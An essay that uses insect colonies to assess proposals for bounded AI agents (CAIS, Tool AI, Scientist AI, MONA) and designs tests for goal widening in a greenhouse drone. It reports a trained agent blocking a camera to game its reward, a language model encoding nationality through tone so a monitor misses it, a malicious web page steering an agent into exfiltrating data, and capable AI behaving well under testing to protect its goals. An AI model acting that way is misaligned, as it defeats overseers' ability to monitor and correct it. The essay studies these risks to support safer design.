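*What wasps can teach us about artificial intelligence* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes how worker wasps build a nest by following the same few rules and responding to what other wasps have already built. Biologists call this stigmergy. The nest fits the space available, though no wasp has a plan of it. The article also describes simple robots that build a protective wall in the same way and could finish it even if half of them shut down.

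That robustness is useful on a building site, but it also shows that a group can be hard to stop even if no robot in it has the goal of surviving. An engineer would have to find most of the robots to stop the wall from growing, unless the system had a central off switch.

Groups can also get around a limit on each member's horizon. A robot that looks 12 steps ahead won't start building the tool that takes 10 steps, because it would make only 6 parts in that time, instead of 12 without the tool. But if other robots have already done three of the steps for unrelated reasons, perhaps by leaving cut metal on the bench, the tool needs only seven more. The robot would then make 3 × (12 − 7) = 15 parts by finishing the tool, so it does, and every robot in the workshop may benefit from a tool that none of them would have built alone.

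Each honeybee forager adds a small load to a store of honey that outlasts her. A series of AI agents could do something similar if each worked for an hour and left its files and tools to the next. No agent would plan beyond its own hour, but the accumulated files and tools could keep growing for years.

Training can make such effects more likely. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, developers also train groups of agents together under a shared objective, which encourages each agent to contribute to the group's success. Selection among colonies shaped the bees in a similar way. The agents might learn small habits that serve the group's long-run result, and a test of any one agent would probably miss them. A builder would have to test the whole group for long enough to let a store build up, and limit the total as well as each agent's share.

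## What insects teach about proposals for narrow AI agents

Researchers have made several proposals for AI with limited goals or powers, arguing from software engineering, law and machine learning theory. Almost none of these proposals were inspired by insects, but insects are still a useful check on them. A bee colony lives under some of the limits they would put on machines, and biologists know a fair amount about what it does under those limits.

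### Services that end with the task

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that many separate AI services could come to do nearly every kind of task without anyone building a single ambitious agent. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a short reference entry on this model, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's clearest example is machine translation. A good translation system has to know something about chemistry, history and sport, but its goal is only to translate the sentence it is given.

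Drexler expects strong optimisation to keep services narrow, contrary to the usual fear. If engineers penalise memory use, computation and side effects, training tends to remove any ability that doesn't help with the task, much as designing a car for racing leaves no room for a busload of passengers. Services also don't improve themselves. A separate service, with its own budget and deadline, would improve a translator, for example.

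In theory, Drexler's proposal covers all five of the bounds that a foraging bee illustrates. He wants to limit objectives in space, time and scope, penalize the use of resources, and leave new goals to the people who order the work. But the limit on amount applies to each task, not to the total across tasks.

Drexler does not make the comparison with bees himself, and he gives a reason to be wary of it. An organism has to keep itself alive, exist continuously and pursue goals in the world, but an engineered system need not do any of these. He thinks people often assume, without noticing, that AI will share traits that only evolution made necessary. This warning helps his case, because if an animal that has to survive can get by with small goals, a machine that doesn't have to survive should be able to do so more easily.

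The honey store is less encouraging, because it builds up from foraging trips that each fit the definition of a service quite well. Drexler expects something similar in an economy of AI services, which as a whole would drift towards more resources and better technology even though no service aimed at either. He calls such drifts tropisms and denies that they amount to a will. That seems right, but it means somebody has to limit the economy's overall growth, in addition to limiting each service.

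In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues make a related proposal for today's AI agents, which is to build large systems out of specialised agents, each with restricted information, tools and computing. For example, no single agent in an office system should combine access to private data, access to untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication, because a malicious page could then get it to send the data out. These limits are mostly on what an agent can do. By their definition, an agent is bounded if some constraint keeps it from fully achieving a set of goals, so a bounded agent could still have an enormously ambitious goal, though they add that its purpose should be legible.

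Hyland and colleagues take their models from cells, firms, markets and immune systems, but wasp colonies would also be a suitable model. The researchers worry that an agent coordinating the others might need access to everything, which would make it the single powerful agent they wanted to avoid. Wasp colonies keep their water supply steady through a shared store, without a coordinator. This supports the proposal for jobs where each worker can sense the state of the work locally, but running an office is probably not one of them.

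### Tools and oracles

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes building Tool AI instead, which is low in at least one of the three. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is highly capable but narrow. To push companies towards tools, Aguirre would cap the computing power that goes into AI systems. He would also make developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm those systems cause, even without proof of fault, as the law already does for keepers of wild animals. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive.

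Only a narrow tool has a bounded goal in the relevant sense, and the bound is on the goal's scope. A passive tool may have no goal of its own and may answer questions about anything. Neither has a built-in limit on how long it runs or how much it collects, although Aguirre wants autonomous systems to come with guarantees that limit what they can do.

Aguirre doesn't discuss insects, but his scheme would group a bee with self-driving cars, as an agent that is autonomous but narrow. Insects are good evidence that such agents can have a lot of practical competence. They aren't evidence about general, passive tools, because a bee acts without waiting for instructions. Aguirre admits that such tools may be hard to keep passive. Greatly increasing autonomy, generality or capability tends to raise the other two, and a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous.

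Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, go further and propose a system with no goals. Their Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories that could explain observations, and the other uses all the plausible theories together to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system keeps no memory between questions and has no control over what happens next. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act, so removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. The Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals and very little ability to act.

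The five bounds don't apply to a system with no goal to limit. Insects don't support the Scientist AI proposal either, since a bee acts all day and understands little, which is close to the opposite of a Scientist AI.

The Scientist AI could still help limit a robot by checking its actions in advance. Suppose a drone's camera shows something white below, which is a plastic sheet with probability 0.9 and a person's shirt with probability 0.1. If descending would injure a person who was there 30 per cent of the time, the chance of injury is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent. A guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the descent, whereas a system that acted only on the most likely explanation would go ahead.

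Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by having a program repeatedly ask it for the next step and carry out the answers. To guard against this, they propose using a second copy to block dangerous questions. They also think that narrow agents with limited training and a limited set of actions, such as self-driving cars, might be safe to operate if they are weak enough, though they warn that such agents could collude. Insects are much better evidence for this modest suggestion than for the main proposal.

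### Rewarding only the next step

To avoid habits like the honeybees' hoarding, which evolution shaped through its long-run results, a builder needs a kind of training in which distant results can't shape early actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer one. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it changes what each step of training maximises:

ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

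MONA: reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step

The overseer looks ahead and approves steps that seem useful. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only plans that made sense to the overseer beforehand.

In one test, an agent in a small grid world had to push a box into a hole. It got 1 point per box and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If the honest route takes 10 steps and the cheating route takes 30, honesty earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points and cheating earns 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, so ordinary training favours cheating. Under MONA, blocking the camera loses the agent 0.01 points and earns no approval. Farquhar and colleagues found that the MONA agent didn't learn to block the camera, and that cheating became more likely as they made training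 account for more future steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between ordinary training and MONA using their public code.

A more realistic test used a language model, which had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor that checked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged this. The model trained with MONA didn't do this.

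MONA limits the horizon during training, where the bees' case suggests that the limit matters most. It does not limit scope, place or amount. Farquhar and colleagues don't mention bees, but one of their experiments supports much the same conclusion. When they based approval on the outcome of the loan decision, which a fixed copy of the model made, the hidden signals came back. An overseer who rewarded a repair robot's early steps according to how many pumps were running years later would be shaping the robot as evolution shaped the bee. An overseer who simply approved of collecting spare seals could also train a robot to hoard them, but would at least know about the hoarding.

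MONA doesn't stop cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that contains the answers to its own tests. It also gives up strategies that are good for reasons no overseer can see. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) proves that when an agent has to choose which experiments to run, any fixed planning horizon, however long, can make it use arbitrarily many times the resources it needs. Such an agent keeps making poor measurements by hand if a better instrument would save resources only beyond its horizon, like the workshop robot that never builds its tool. MONA could avoid some of this waste, because an overseer who knows what the instrument is for can approve each step of building it.

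### A proposal that does start from animals

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) is the only one of these papers to take animals as the main model for AI, and it reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. "Bounded" describes the agent's alignment, not its goals. An agent has bounded alignment if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what we expect of other people and of trained dogs. Minai thinks a generally intelligent agent can't be aligned any better than this. He would raise such agents in stages, as parents raise children, and teach them values from the start.

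Minai argues that even a robot waiter would need self-motivation, imagination and lifelong, open-ended learning, because otherwise it would keep making bad choices or asking for help. He says it would also need its own drives, the most basic being self-preservation. His proposal therefore imposes none of the five bounds, and it deliberately allows agents to form new goals.

Insects don't fit Minai's picture of general intelligence very well. He defines it as an agent's ability to exploit its own environment in almost every situation it meets there, including very new ones. Bees meet a good part of this definition, but there is no sign that they have most of the attributes on his list. He also says we can understand why a bee stings when we swat it, because we fight back too. But a worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a person, so the sting can't serve her own survival. Evolution selected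 colonies, and the worker's drives fit the colony's needs. An engineer with a different design objective has no obvious reason to make self-preservation an agent's most basic drive.

Minai has a better point about unfamiliar situations. The general robots of 2026 still need a person ready to step in, much as he predicts for machines without the attributes he describes. A bee's success in a meadow doesn't show that a machine with a bee's drives could run a dining room.

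### What buyers want

Even if narrow designs are safer, people may not buy them. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. Tools are slower, because they have to wait for a person to act on their advice. Agents can also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and how to use their computing power.

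Suppose a drone takes one picture of each of 2,400 plants, and a grower has to approve every picture. At five seconds per picture, the approvals would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and most growers would soon turn off the approval step.

The market has so far mostly moved in the direction Gwern expected. By 2026, Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind were offering customers robot models that follow many kinds of instructions. Hyland and colleagues mention OpenClaw, a personal agent whose success led to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post with little human oversight.

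According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Drexler's report left the impression that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task, and it neglected foundation models, which are large models that a company trains once and then adapts to many uses. Foundation models also weaken his argument that efficiency will keep services narrow. A customer who rents a general model for one job pays almost nothing extra for its other abilities, so there is little pressure to remove them.

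Small robots such as Bee-Nav's drone still face pressure to limit computation because they have to carry their own computer and battery. Hyland and colleagues expect rising costs to push more AI onto small devices, where narrow abilities are often enough, though they warn that coordinating many specialized systems can cancel the savings. A manufacturer could also use a general model to train a small network for one job, then ship only the small network.

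This reply to Gwern is sound, but it applies only to the machines that people worry about least. A 200-gram drone stays narrow because it can't carry the hardware for a more general system. A humanoid robot, or any robot with a dependable link to a server, doesn't have this limit, so keeping it narrow would require something else, such as the lighter liability Aguirre proposes.

### A drone for a greenhouse

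A narrow design might suit the job of checking tomato plants for mildew. In a greenhouse 80 m long and 40 m wide, with 2,400 plants and a charging dock in the middle, the corners would be 45 m from the dock. By the rule of thumb from Bee-Nav's simulations, a drone that has learned the 10 m around its dock can find its way back from about 51 m, so the corners are just about within range. An engineer could build the drone from six modules.

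| Module | What it does | Its bound |
|---|---|---|
| Homing | Brings the drone back to the dock | Place: it knows one home |
| Row following | Flies along a row until it sees the end marker | Place: it works only between marked rows |
| Avoidance | Turns away from leaves, wires and people | Horizon: it responds only to what is close now |
| Mildew detector | Scores each picture for signs of mildew | Scope: it recognises nothing else |
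| Counter | Sends the drone home after 400 plants or at 30 per cent charge | Amount, for one flight |
| Dock latch | Releases the drone once a day, on its own clock | Amount, for the whole season |

Each night the dock passes the pictures to the grower and wipes the drone's memory, so nothing accumulates from day to day. None of the modules can form a new goal. The engineer should also tune them on how well a single flight goes, not on the size of the harvest.

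This drone can't treat a plant or detect an insect pest. If a trolley blocks a row, it skips the row and reports the gap. If somebody moves the dock, it lands when its battery runs low and stays there until a person finds it. The daily limit also gives infections time to spread. At 400 plants a day, the drone inspects each plant every six days. If the number of infected plants doubles every three days, one infected plant will have become four by the next visit, so the grower will want more flights.

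The grower may also want to ask questions, such as why the plants by the east door are wilting. Suppose the engineer adds a language model that can plan and use the other modules as tools. This removes most of the drone's bounds. The planner can interpret the pictures itself, so the drone is no longer restricted to detecting mildew. It can give the drone a second home by ordering a learning flight around the packing shed. If it keeps notes for the next day's flight, the drone now has a memory that lasts beyond each day's work. The planner may also infer that the wilting is related to watering and set itself the goal of gaining access to the irrigation system.

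The latch still holds, because it has its own clock and receives no messages from the planner. An engineer can count on the limits that the planner can't affect. Hyland and colleagues recommend giving a coordinator a narrow mandate. Here, that could mean letting the planner choose only the order of the rows, without notes or other tools. But then it couldn't find out why the plants are wilting, which was the reason for adding it.

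### Five tests, and what would count as widening

Before trusting such a drone, with or without the planner, an engineer should check whether its goal is still the one she gave it. Odd behaviour alone doesn't show that the goal has widened, since habits and mistakes can also cause it. The goal has widened if the drone pursues something outside its limits on what, where, when or how much, and finds another way to get it when it becomes harder to get. The second condition distinguishes a wider goal from a habit, which would continue unchanged.

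In the first test, the engineer changes the reward's value, as psychologists do with rats, by telling the drone before take-off that mildew pictures no longer count. A drone that flies its usual route anyway is acting from habit, which wastes electricity but isn't a wider goal. The planner would show signs of a wider goal if it tried to get the old setting restored or took up another project that nobody had assigned.

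Next, she hangs a curtain across a row to block the drones' usual route. The simple drone should skip the row. The one with the planner may go round by another aisle, which is no more alarming than a bumblebee finding a new way to sugar. If it leaves the greenhouse to get round the curtain, she should restrict its permitted means, but its goal may be the same as before. It would be more worrying if the drone kept guarding the aisle after taking its pictures, because access would then have become a goal in itself.

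For the third test, she gives the drone everything it needs for its task and also places spare resources within its reach, such as a second charged dock, extra storage or a password. The drone should take none of the extras. If it does take any, she should make them harder to reach and see whether it works harder to get them. A honeybee colony would do badly on this test because it would take extra nectar even when it already had enough.

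Some failures appear late, as GPT-4o mini's did in the BioBlue experiment, so the engineer should run a separate test that lasts a whole season and includes any other drones that will share the greenhouse. She should plot whatever the drone could accumulate, such as notes, stored pictures and flight time, and each line should stay flat. If a line keeps rising, the cause may only be a software fault, so she should clear the store and see whether the drone rebuilds it elsewhere.

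Finally, she tests the drone with fake cues, such as a printed photograph of a mildewed leaf or a false end marker. Most narrow drones will fall for these, as beetles fall for bottles. This shows that the drone is easy to fool, but not whether it is ambitious. But if it keeps returning to the photograph because the photograph scores well, its goal has shifted from finding mildew to collecting high scores. If it starts to protect the photograph or look for more like it, its goal has also widened.

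Passing each test once proves little. Aguirre wants guarantees that state the probability of a failure and justify it, and simple statistics can give a rough estimate. If a drone shows no widening in n independent runs, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the chance per run is below about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, that upper limit is 1 per cent. At that rate, a drone that flies once a day could still fail three or four times a year, so the engineer would need several thousand runs, most of them in simulation, to promise a much lower rate.

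The calculation also assumes that the drone behaves in tests as it does at work. This is reasonable for the six modules, which cannot tell a test from normal work. It is less safe for the planner. Bengio and colleagues warn that a capable AI may act as its makers wish during testing to protect goals they would want to change.
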